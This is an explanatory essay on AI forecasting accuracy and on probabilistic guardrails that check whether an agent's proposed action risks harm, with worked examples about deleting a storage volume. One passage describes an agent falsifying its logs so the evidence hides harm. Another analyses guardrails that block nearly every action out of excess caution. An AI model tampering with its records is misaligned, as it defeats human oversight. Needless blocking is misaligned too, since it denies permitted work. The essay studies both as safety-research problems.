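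Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* that the human baseline was two years old. It pointed out that the superforecasters answered in July 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update, although teams usually do better than individuals. The institute had acknowledged that its comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

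Good Judgment also questioned how novel the market questions are. One was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, for which there is a long temperature record. The company noted that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, so a good score might mostly reflect those prices.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis from August, tested 527 entries against the market. After correcting for the number of tests, it found that 442 did significantly worse and none did significantly better. Without the correction, only Cassi's system (*p* = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (*p* = 0.017) did significantly better. Chance alone would produce about two such results among the 90 entries that weren't clearly worse than the market. But other people had already singled out these two, which makes luck a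 less convincing explanation.

Dominus describes the test as a comparison with the price each entrant was shown. However, the scores subtract the error of the price on the day the forecasts were due. That price is ten days newer and harder to beat, so an entrant could improve on the price in its prompt and still fail the test. The table shows both prices' scores on the benchmark's Brier Index, where always saying 50% scores about 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

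| Forecasts on market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The first row matters most for an agent in a novel situation, because the agent has no market price to start from. Without a price, these models did little better than forecasting 50% on every question. They are plain models that lack the elaborate research of the best entrants, so the row doesn't show how well Cassi's system would do without a price. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and their score comes from only 57 resolved questions.

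Another test used the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the *Financial Times* found that an AI forecaster matched the market but did not beat it, and that the AI's written reasons relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment adds that its superforecasters were 100% confident of the September 2025 cut when the market put the probability in the low 90s. This is weak evidence of skill, because when a single event happens, the forecaster who gave it the highest probability always scores best.

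### Professionals against bots

Metaculus makes a more current comparison. Each season its professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots, which can't see the professionals' answers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports how ten professionals scored against the ten best bots.

| Season | Professionals' lead, points per question |
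|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | 11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

Metaculus builds these scores from the logarithmic score. On a yes-or-no question, a lead of 20 points corresponds to giving the actual outcome 60% when the opponent gave it 49%. A lead of 0.26 points corresponds to 60% against 59.8%.

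The summer lead of 0.26 points has a two-sided p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the true gap could be roughly 6 points in either direction. The improvement since spring 2025 is much too large to be explained by noise of that size, but the data are too noisy to tell which team is now better. In spring 2026 the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the overall result was close to even because many of the bots' wins were larger.

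The bots' performance also depends on combining them carefully. In summer 2026 the team of ten nearly matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots trailed them by 12 points, and professionals took the top four individual places.

### What a tournament win proves

On 5 September 2026 an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AIs came second and fifth in a field of hundreds. Jeffrey Liang estimates that he built the winner in less than 150 hours. It beat bots from four startups with over $15 million in funding. Preseen missed the top five, although one of its developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months.

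A high tournament rank is good evidence of some forecasting skill but weak evidence of calibration. Suppose ten independent events each have an 80% chance of happening. A calibrated bot forecasts 80% for each, while an overconfident one forecasts 95%. The overconfident bot gets the better logarithmic score if at most one event fails to happen, which has a 38% chance. Over 100 such events, its chance of getting the better score is only about 1%. But tournament questions often depend on the same war, election or oil price, so 100 of them may provide far less evidence than 100 independent ones.

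With hundreds of entrants, the winner is likely to have been lucky as well as good. The cup rewards forecasters who are close to the truth for longest, so a bot can rank higher by answering early. A calibration record for the winning bot would be better evidence than its rank, but only about questions that resolve within about four months.

### If the opposition wins

Many decisions depend on *conditional* forecasts, such as the chance of a recession if the opposition wins an election. A later post on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions and expected it to improve gradually.

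Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer the question behind a decision. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad before an election. The opposition wins 80% of the time in a bad economy and 40% of the time in a good one. Next year's economy will be bad with a probability of 70% if it is bad now and 20% if it is good now, whoever wins. Then

$$P(\text{bad next year} \mid \text{opposition wins}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4} \approx 53\%.$$

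If the opposition loses, the same calculation gives 33%. A voter might blame the opposition for the 20-point difference, although in this example the election has no effect on the economy.

The remedy is to forecast separately for each state of the present economy, then average the results using how likely each state is now:

$$P(Y \text{ if we bring about } X) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, z)\,P(z).$$

This gives 45% whoever wins. The sum is correct only if *z* includes everything that influences both the election and next year's economy. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a panel of people but manageable for an AI. At least one company already tries something similar, according to the post, though nobody has studied how well it works.

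An agent choosing an action also needs this causal probability. If engineers mostly delete storage volumes they already know are unused, few past deletions will have caused problems. That low rate is a poor guide to what happens when an agent deletes a volume it knows nothing about.

### Forecasts for the next decade

Long-range forecasts are hard to check because the outcomes arrive so late. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters predicting 300 days ahead distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicting 60 days ahead. There is much less evidence about forecasts made decades ahead. Alexander mentions one study of 25-year forecasts, but it tested people, not AI systems. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the startup Mantic, thinks human judgement is still better than AI for forecasts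 spanning years, but capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

Developers can speed up the test by giving a bot only documents from before some past date and asking it what happened next. This works for short horizons if the underlying model finished training before the outcomes occurred. A ten-year horizon would require a capable model trained only on text at least ten years old. Even a hundred such forecasts would all concern the same decade, so one unexpected war or invention could make most of them wrong.

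### The 5% forecast and the Navier–Stokes proof

Forecasters' errors about AI progress have attracted the most attention. Forecasters underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament, and Astral Codex Ten reports that leading human and AI forecasters did so again in summer 2026, when they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each solution.

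The 5% figure is second-hand. The post mentions it in passing, without the exact question or the forecasters' names, and the nearest published forecasts are about something else. LEAP (2025), a Forecasting Research Institute survey, asked in August and September 2025 when AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. The Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) is about the next problem solved, whenever that happens, and its forecast stood at 38% in late 2025.

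Simple methods also give figures near 5%. No AI solved a Millennium problem in the 25 years from 2001 to 2025, so Laplace's rule of succession gives 1/27, or 3.7%, for 2026. If the yearly chance is constant, the experts' 60% by 2040 implies about 6% a year, which includes cases where AI only assists.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for fluid flow. The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* describes the claimed proof, in which a smooth external force acts on a fluid at rest and a vortex forms whose speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI says this establishes C and D, two of the statements that the official problem accepts as solutions. It published the argument with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Experts still have to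 check whether the formal statement means the same as the official problem, because the computer can't.

In early coverage, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) presented the problem as solved, while Howlett's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* (2026) was more cautious. Two weeks after the announcement, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it.

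Official recognition will take much longer. 24tv.ua's *Неизвестная модель OpenAI решила математическую задачу, над которой работали почти 100 лет* explains that the Clay institute considers awarding a prize only after a solution has been published in a scientific publication, at least two years have passed and the solution is generally accepted. OpenAI has said it won't claim the money. So a question that required a prize in 2026 could not have resolved yes, and its correct probability was close to zero. If a question required only a proof that experts believe, the event seems to have happened.

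### Bad luck, one shared error or the wrong method?

Some of the experts Alexander consulted see no problem, because events with a 5% chance should happen 5% of the time. That is a fair reply to the Millennium forecast alone. If forecasters correctly give each of 40 independent events a 5% chance, there is an 87% chance that at least one will happen, and people will remember that one. A list of famous failures is therefore poor evidence of bad forecasting without all the other forecasts from the same people.

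Luck is a less plausible explanation for many misses than for a few, but, as with the language-model results in the 2022 tournament, the misses may all come from one surprise about the speed of progress. If so, people made one mistake about AI progress between 2022 and 2026, and later forecasts need not be too low.

This explanation works well for forecasts that people made at the same time, as in 2022, but less well for a series of forecasts over several years. By summer 2026, forecasters knew that AI had won Olympiad gold and had beaten many earlier predictions. Someone who has fully learned from past errors should expect their next forecast to be as likely too high as too low. If the forecasts were still too low after each revision, the forecasters weren't learning enough.

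The remaining explanation is that base rates fail when a field changes quickly. Most forecasters start from a historical frequency and adjust it slightly, which usually works better than reasoning from a big idea. For AI, they may have done better by reasoning from a big idea such as *scaling laws*, which describe how models improve with more computing power and data. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* offers some support for this explanation. The median forecast for Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, was 20 percentage points too low, and Epoch AI suspects this was partly because respondents didn't extrapolate the existing trend. But Epoch AI treats Cybench as an exception among the 2025 forecasts.

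Extrapolating a trend also relies on past data, but it assumes that the rate of change, rather than the current state, will continue. The status quo reminder in Metaculus's prompt is good advice for most questions, but in AI the status quo has been rapid improvement. Neither approach uses everything people knew about Navier–Stokes. The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR that his colleagues agreed it would be the next Millennium problem to be solved, and a count of past years leaves that out.

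On the current evidence, a weakness in the method seems the most likely reason for the repeated underestimates, though the Millennium forecast adds little evidence for this. There is also no easy fix. The institute's experts told Alexander that if you ask an AI forecaster to assume fast AI progress, it raises its estimates for every question about AI without working out what would follow.

### Replaying the same position

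A complete record of AI forecasts would help distinguish these explanations. If forecasters were merely unlucky, about 5% of all the events they put at 5% should happen. If they made one shared mistake, their errors should no longer be mostly in the same direction once they have corrected it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, over the previous nine months, its panel raised its expectations of AI's impact, so the accuracy of the panel's newer forecasts will help test this explanation. If base rates are the problem, forecasters should also be too conservative about other fast-changing fields. The 2022 forecasts of carbon capture were much too high, which is weak evidence against such a general pattern.

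Unlike real events, a game can provide many outcomes for each forecast. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which players develop civilisations over many turns. A forecaster reads a report on the current state of a game and answers questions about its future, any number of turns ahead. The program then continues the game and scores the answers. The researchers can also score causal forecasts by creating pairs of games that differ by one intervention.

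Researchers can also reload a saved game and play the same position a thousand times. If a forecaster gave an event a 5% chance and it happened in 200 of the replays, bad luck can't explain the error, since chance would typically move the count by only about seven from the expected 50. Researchers could then repeat the test on many unrelated games, so that one shared surprise couldn't affect them all. If the forecasts were accurate in games where technology advanced slowly but too low in games where it advanced quickly, that would be good evidence that the forecasters rely too much on the past.

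Alexander accepts that the real world is harder to forecast than Freeciv, but he suggests that the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting may be similar in both. This is a reasonable hope, but it is untested. The larger limitation is that players cannot invent anything that Freeciv's rules leave out, however often researchers replay the game.

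## A guardrail built on competing hypotheses: when one probability is not enough

An AI forecaster that takes the median of its draft forecasts may discard the only one that accounted for something new. A system meant to prevent harm could instead act on the most worrying forecast that is still plausible. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out the mathematics of such a *guardrail*, a program that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks it if the estimated probability of harm is too high.

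The problem is like that of a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the majority can overrule the one member who correctly expects harm. If it always acts on the highest estimate of harm, it can't underestimate the harm, but one implausible theory can block every action. The guardrail therefore needs a rule for which theories to ignore.

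### Three hypotheses about a storage volume

Suppose an agent wants to delete a storage volume. After reading the logs, it has the following credences about what uses the volume.

| Hypothesis | Credence | Probability of harm from deletion | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing uses it | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| A yearly archive job uses it | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| The live system uses it | 1% | 50% | 0.50% |

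The products add up to an average of 0.68%, far below the 5% threshold for asking a human in the opening example, so an agent that uses the average goes ahead. It would ask if it used the worst hypothesis instead, which gives 50%, ten times the threshold.

If the credences are accurate, acting on the average would lose about 680 over 1,000 unrelated deletions like this one, while asking would lose 5,000. But the deletions may be related. If all 1,000 volumes have the same unknown use, there is a 1% chance that acting every time would lose about 50,000, although a sensible agent would stop after the first few failures. The credences may also be wrong. The average reaches 5% when the credence in the live system is about 9.7%, so a tenfold error in that credence would make deletion a mistake.

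### Two bounds on the true risk

Let $w_t(\tau)$ be the agent's credence in hypothesis $\tau$ after *t* observations, and $h_\tau(x)$ the probability of harm from action *x* if $\tau$ is true. The true hypothesis is $\tau^*$, and the agent must have given it nonzero credence at the start.

For independent observations from one fixed source, Bengio and colleagues choose the hypothesis with the largest product of credence and harm:

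$$\tilde{\tau} = \arg\max_\tau\; w_t(\tau)\,h_\tau(x).$$

They prove that, with probability 1, there is some number of observations after which

$$h_{\tau^*}(x) \le h_{\tilde{\tau}}(x).$$

With enough independent data, the true hypothesis eventually has the highest credence. The chosen hypothesis then has no more credence than the true one, but its product of credence and harm probability is at least as large, so its harm probability must be at least as high as the true one's. In the table, the rule chooses the live system and estimates the probability of harm at 50%.

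An agent can't tell from the theorem when it has enough data. Suppose the live system uses the volume, but the agent gives that hypothesis only 0.1% credence and gives "nothing uses it" 90.9%. Multiplying that 0.1% by the 50% chance of harm gives 0.05%, which is smaller than the 0.09% for "nothing uses it". Under the rule, the agent therefore picks "nothing uses it" and estimates the chance of harm at 0.1%, when it is really 50%.

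An agent's observations are rarely independent, because what it does now affects what it sees next. As a result, the true hypothesis may never become the most credible. Bengio and colleagues prove that the agent's credence in it is still unlikely to fall far. With probability at least $1-\delta$, that credence never drops below $\delta$ times its starting value. The proof uses the inverse of the credence, which never rises on average when the true hypothesis generates the data. They compare this inverse to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to make money on. Such a stock has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting price.

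The guardrail can therefore ignore hypotheses whose credence is low enough. It sorts the hypotheses by credence and keeps one in play if its credence is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined credence of itself and everything ranked above it. If $\alpha < \delta\,w_0(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$h_{\tau^*}(x) \le \max_{\tau \text{ in play}} h_\tau(x)$$

for every action at every time. The next table applies this to the storage volume, assuming that the agent gave the three hypotheses equal credence before reading the logs.

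| Cut-off $\alpha$ | Uses still in play | Harm estimate | Chance that the bound ever fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | none | 0.1% | at most 60% |
| 0.05 | none, archive | 1% | at most 15% |
| 0.01 | none, archive, live system | 50% | at most 3% |

A lower cut-off makes the bound more reliable but blocks more actions. The estimate can change abruptly. At 95% confidence, the highest permitted cut-off is just under 0.0167, which excludes the live system and gives an estimate of 1%. At 97% confidence, it is just under 0.01, which includes the live system and raises the estimate to 50%.

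Longer lists of hypotheses make this worse. With 1,000 equally credible hypotheses at the start, 95% confidence requires a cut-off below 0.00005, so a hypothesis with a credence of one in 20,000 can block an action. Evidence can't always remove such a hypothesis. The claim that deletions are harmless up to number 10,000 and catastrophic afterwards makes the same predictions as "deletions are harmless" for the first 10,000 deletions, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio between the two credences unchanged throughout them. If the guardrail then blocks deletion 10,001, the agent never finds out which claim was right. Bengio and colleagues list this excessive caution among their open problems and suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating safe behaviour.

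A low cut-off can help stop agents from tampering with their own records. The hypotheses "this action destroys data" and "the log will record that this action destroyed data" make identical predictions as long as the log works. Once an agent has falsified the log, the evidence starts to favour the second. A guardrail that considers both hypotheses can block the first act of tampering, provided that the true hypothesis counts tampering as harm.

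### Slot machines that explode

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated gambling game. In each episode the agent could play up to 25 times, choosing among ten slot-machine arms, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list determined which features added to an arm's average reward, and every reward included random noise. If a reward exceeded a fixed level, the machine exploded and the episode ended, so the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous.

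There are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible hidden lists. The agent started with equal credence in each and updated after every reward. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail, comparing the two cautious rules with one that used the average harm probability and one that was given the true hidden list.

The rule for dependent data rejected almost every action when its cut-off was very low, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With a high cut-off, it rejected few actions and the agent died often. Cut-offs in between did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward and sometimes the reverse. The rule for independent data, whose assumptions the game violates, was about as restrictive as the first rule with a low cut-off. When the limit on acceptable harm allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of an explosion, the agent died in many episodes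 even with the cheating guardrail, since 25 actions at 10% each would kill it 93% of the time.

This gives little support to the cautious rules, but the test also favours averaging. The experimenters drew the hidden list at random from the same 1,024 lists that the agent considered equally likely, so the average was calibrated by design. Caution should help most when the agent's starting credences are wrong or its hypotheses don't include the true one, and the game had neither problem.

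The experiment also shows that a practical cut-off is far from one that gives a useful guarantee. With 1,024 equally credible lists, 95% confidence again requires a cut-off of about 0.00005. At high cut-offs, the guardrail usually underestimated the harm of actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion. It still overestimated harm in most cases overall, because it overestimated the harm of the less dangerous actions.

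### Guardrails after 2024

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a guardrail of this kind as one use of a "Scientist AI", a system that estimates probabilities but has no goals of its own. It also identified a problem for novel situations. A conditional probability is undefined when its condition has probability zero, so the guardrail may have no meaningful estimate of what happens "if the agent migrates this one-off system". The paper suggested rejecting questions whose condition is too improbable, particularly where harm could result.

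Yoshua Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build this system. Canada and Germany are providing 300 million Canadian dollars, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes the immediate goal as a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models.

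LawZero's main theoretical paper so far, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), concerns whether anyone could trust the predictor inside the guardrail. It describes a predictor trained to approximate the average over all hypotheses, given a fixed set of data. Developers never reward the predictor for the effects of its predictions. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with staying silent. This test is relative, so a rise from 0.1% to 0.68% counts the same as a rise from 10% to 43%.

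The paper proves that

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R.$$

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training loss, before training favours any of them, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues haven't measured either number, but they argue that both should be small, because a predictor would be dangerous in their sense only if it underestimated harm in a coordinated way over many questions.

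The guarantee is also relative to the average that the predictor approximates, not to the truth. In the storage example, a predictor that matched that average exactly would report 0.68% even if the live system used the volume. Nor does the guarantee cover the main dangers in a novel situation. The 2026 paper explicitly leaves open whether the data contain enough information to recognise a hazard, and it excludes harm from honest mistakes.

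Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, make an agent cautious by giving it hypotheses that allow rewards as low as −*L*, although the real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and could lose a lot. It hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its expected reward falls to −1 or below. If *L* is 100 and the agent otherwise expects a reward of 1, it hands over control once the chance of being stuck at the lowest reward reaches about 2%.

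They prove that if an unprecedented event has a simple description, a mentor will cause it before the agent does, if either ever does. The mentor needs to know only one safe action and doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one. The agent also follows the mentor for randomly timed periods to learn better strategies, and the probability of starting one falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step one million. But the agent relies on an idealised prior that no computer can calculate exactly, and the proofs assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses.

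### If the truth is not on the list

A 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues gives a simple example of what can happen without that assumption. A coin is fair, but the agent believes it is biased one way or the other. Suppose the agent considers only a 60% and a 40% chance of heads, and starts with equal credence in each. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% hypothesis by 1.5, and every tail divides them by 1.5. After 55 heads and 45 tails, an unremarkable result for a fair coin, the odds are 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 58 to 1, so the agent is 98% confident in a false hypothesis. As the tosses continue, it will switch between the two hypotheses infinitely often, becoming almost certain each time.

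If one hypothesis on the list fits independent data better than the others, the credences concentrate on it. But that hypothesis may fit best because it predicts thousands of routine deletions well, and it could still be wrong about the harm from an unusual deletion.

Solomonoff's prior avoids the problem in theory because it already includes every computable hypothesis. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that an agent can treat a newly invented hypothesis as if it had been on the list from the start. Its initial weight depends on the length of its shortest description, so a hypothesis patched to fit the data starts with less weight. A real agent can consider only a short list, though, and the rule doesn't help until someone thinks of the missing hypothesis.

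A catch-all hypothesis, "something else uses the volume", makes the list complete but makes no prediction about the log. Suppose the catch-all starts with a credence of 4%, and the log entry has a probability of 20% if one of the listed uses is correct. If the entry has a probability of 1% under "something else", the catch-all's credence falls to 0.2%. If that probability is 90%, the credence rises to 16%. Neither likelihood is more correct, because "something else" covers uses that would make the entry almost certain and others that would make it almost impossible.

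Researchers meet the same problem outside AI safety. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) averages several theories to estimate whether AI systems are conscious. It considers adding an unknown theory but finds no clear way to set that theory's probability or predictions, and it advises caution about the averaged results. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) uses narrower catch-alls. For each piece of evidence that two families of physical theories could explain, it adds the hypothesis that some other viable theory explains it. This works for evidence already observed. An agent could add the hypothesis "some unlisted process caused this log entry", but it couldn't use that hypothesis to predict what would happen if it deleted the volume.

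The cautious guardrail handles a catch-all hypothesis particularly badly. If the catch-all is above the cut-off, the guardrail blocks nearly every deletion, because some unlisted use could make harm certain and so the worst case is 100%. If the catch-all is below the cut-off, the guardrail ignores it completely.

### Counting what has appeared only once

Repeated sampling does provide a way to estimate how much a list is missing. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, whose estimate Kalai and colleagues used for birthdays. If $N_1$ of the categories in a sample of *N* cases have appeared exactly once, then

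$$P(\text{the next case belongs to a new category}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}.$$

Suppose a company has found out what 200 of its storage volumes are for, and eight of the uses appeared only once. The chance that the next volume has a use not yet on the list is about 8/200, or 4%. If you remove one of the 200 volumes at random, its use is missing from the other 199 exactly when that use appeared only once, which happens 4% of the time. If the volumes are exchangeable, the same reasoning applies to the next volume, except that it is compared with 200 volumes instead of 199, which makes little difference.

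The estimate depends on how the company sorts the uses. If it records the exact name of each program, all 200 may be different, which would make the estimate 100%. If it records only "in use" and "not in use", the estimate is probably zero. The method also gives only the total probability of unseen uses, not how dangerous they are.

The formula gives no useful estimate for a single novel event. With no earlier migrations, it is 0/0, and after one it is 1/1, because the only category so far has appeared once. The company could count storage volumes instead, but a migration isn't another draw from the same collection. Treating it as one would be a judgement about the reference class, for which the count provides no evidence.

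### Separate prices for buying and selling

An agent that can't justify any single probability might use a range of probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg made a case for this in 1961 with two urns of 100 balls each. The first contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second contains red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whether the prize is for drawing red or black.

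No single credence explains both preferences. Preferring the known urn for a bet on red implies a credence below 50% in drawing red from the unknown urn, and preferring it for a bet on black implies the same for black. But the two credences must add up to 100%. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) points out that the symmetry between the colours implies 50% for both urns, so a Bayesian agent should be indifferent between them. A range of probabilities for the unknown urn, say from 30% to 70%, explains the preferences if people judge each bet by its worst case.

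This is an *imprecise probability*, a set or interval of probabilities instead of a single number. Peter Walley developed it into a general betting theory in 1991. De Finetti required a single price at which the agent would either buy or sell a bet, but Walley allowed two. For example, an agent might buy a $1 ticket on a claim at any price below 20 cents and sell one at any price above 70 cents. Between those prices, it needn't trade.

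The agent still has to avoid a sure loss. Selling a ticket on a claim for 70 cents has the same result as buying a ticket against it for 30 cents, so our agent pays at most 20 cents for a ticket on the claim and 30 cents for one against it. One of the two always pays a dollar, so no trader can profit by selling it both. If it paid up to 60 cents and 55 cents instead, a trader could sell it both tickets for $1.15 and make 15 cents. An agent with separate buying and selling prices is safe from this kind of Dutch book as long as the most it would pay for the two tickets totals no more than a dollar.

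### Choosing with a range

The usual rule for decisions is to choose the option with the best worst case. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that this rule follows from natural axioms about preferences, and credits Isaac Levi with the term *credal set* for the set of probabilities. In the storage example, harm has a probability between 0.1% and 50%, so deleting has an expected loss between 0.1 and 50. Asking is the better choice under this rule because it has a loss of 5, compared with a worst case of 50 for deleting.

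Levi himself favoured a more permissive rule, under which an agent may choose any option that is best for at least one probability in the set. Deleting is best at 0.1% and asking is best at 50%, so the agent may choose either. If one person would always catch the mistake, asking two people at a loss of 10 is never best, so the agent may not choose it.

The permissive rule reflects the evidence better, but it gives the agent no answer when the range of probabilities is wide enough to affect the decision. The worst-case rule always gives an answer, though sometimes a poor one. If asking meant a loss of 49 instead of 5, the agent would still ask, to avoid a possible expected loss of 50. This holds even if the 50% probability of harm came from a hypothesis that barely met the cut-off and every other hypothesis put it at 0.1%. The worst-case rule still seems the better choice when an action is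 irreversible and the alternative involves little loss.

### Refusing a certain gain

Adam Elga argued in 2010 that no decision rule for imprecise probabilities is satisfactory. He imagined offering an agent two bets, one right after the other, with the agent knowing in advance that it would be offered both.

| | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet for the claim | +$15 | −$10 |
| Bet against the claim | −$10 | +$15 |
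| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 |

Each bet is equivalent to buying a $25 ticket for $10, or 40 cents per dollar of payout. Our agent pays at most 20 cents for the claim and 30 cents against it, so if it considers the bets separately, it refuses both and gives up the certain $5 profit from taking them together. An agent with a single credence would refuse the bet for the claim only if that credence were below 40%, and the bet against it only if it were above 60%. It would therefore always accept at least one.

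One reply is that the agent should plan ahead. Accepting both bets guarantees $5 and refusing both yields $0, so the worst-case rule favours accepting both. The agent will also stick to this plan, because once it has bet against the claim, stopping could mean an expected loss of $2.50, while adding the other bet guarantees $5.

This reply is weaker for the permissive rule. After betting against the claim, the agent may still refuse the other bet, because refusing is better if the claim's probability is below 40%. Defenders can add a rule that an agent must never complete a sequence of choices that is worse than another whatever happens, so an agent that has refused one bet must accept the other. Elga objects to such rules because the refused bet no longer affects what the agent can win or lose, so it seems odd for it to settle the next decision.

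Others reply that missing a gain is less serious than suffering a loss, and that an agent makes no mistake by refusing one bet if it doesn't expect the other. That seems right for a single offer. But planning ahead requires an agent to connect its decisions, and language model agents often handle related requests in separate sessions, so such an agent could refuse both bets every time.

### Evidence that widens the range

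A range can also respond strangely to evidence. Suppose the agent knows that a coin is fair and has no idea of the proportion of red balls in Ellsberg's unknown urn, so its range for red is 0% to 100%. Someone tosses the coin and draws a ball. They then report a "match" if the coin landed heads and the ball is red, or tails and black. If *r* is the probability of red, then

$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{0.5r}{0.5r + 0.5(1-r)} = r.$$

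The probability of heads was exactly 50%, but after a match it could be anything from 0% to 100%. After a mismatch it is 1 − *r*, which has the same range. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed this effect, known as *dilation*, in 1993.

Dilation can make an agent lose money. Before the report, an agent that uses the worst-case rule would pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. Afterwards, the worst-case value of the ticket is zero, so the agent would sell it for 10 cents. It loses 30 cents whichever report it hears, so it would have done better not to hear one.

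The opposite problem is a range of probabilities that never narrows. If an agent's set includes every possible prior over the failure rate, some of those priors are as strong as if they were based on a billion earlier failures. After 1,000 successful deletions, the probability of failure is still near 100% under those priors and near 0% under others, so the agent has learned nothing from its record.

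Walley's solution was to limit how stubborn the priors can be. If each prior counts for as much as *s* observations, then after *k* failures in *n* deletions the range is

$$\frac{k}{n+s} \;\text{ to }\; \frac{k+s}{n+s}.$$

Before the first migration, the agent has no record, so the range is 0% to 100%. It narrows to 0% to 5% after 38 deletions without a failure if *s* = 2, or after 19 if *s* = 1. The agent must also judge which *s* to use, because the evidence doesn't determine it, though the choice has less effect as the record grows.

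### Hypotheses that leave things out

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is a worst-case theory for agents that can't describe the world completely. A hypothesis may cover only part of the world, such as that backups succeed on weekdays, with nothing specified about weekends. The agent then assumes the worst about weekends. Its hypotheses don't have to include a complete description of the world, as long as one of them is a correct partial description.

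Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain how the theory avoids the kind of inconsistency that the coin illustrates. Each hypothesis has a probability distribution $\mu$, a scale $\lambda$ and an offset *b*, and values a payoff *g* at $\lambda\mu(g) + b$, where $\mu(g)$ is the average payoff. Let *L* be 1 for histories that fit a new observation and 0 for the rest. The update is

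$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mu((1-L)\,g)\big),$$

followed by a rescaling that doesn't affect which option is best. Ordinary conditioning discards the histories that the observation rules out. Here the offset keeps what the agent would have earned in them.

The next table applies this to the ticket on heads after a report of a match, assuming the agent would have kept its ticket after a mismatch. The entries are expected payoffs in dollars, before rescaling.

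| | All balls red | All balls black | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the ticket | 0.50 + 0 | 0 + 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sell it for 10 cents | 0.05 + 0 | 0.05 + 0.50 | 0.05 |

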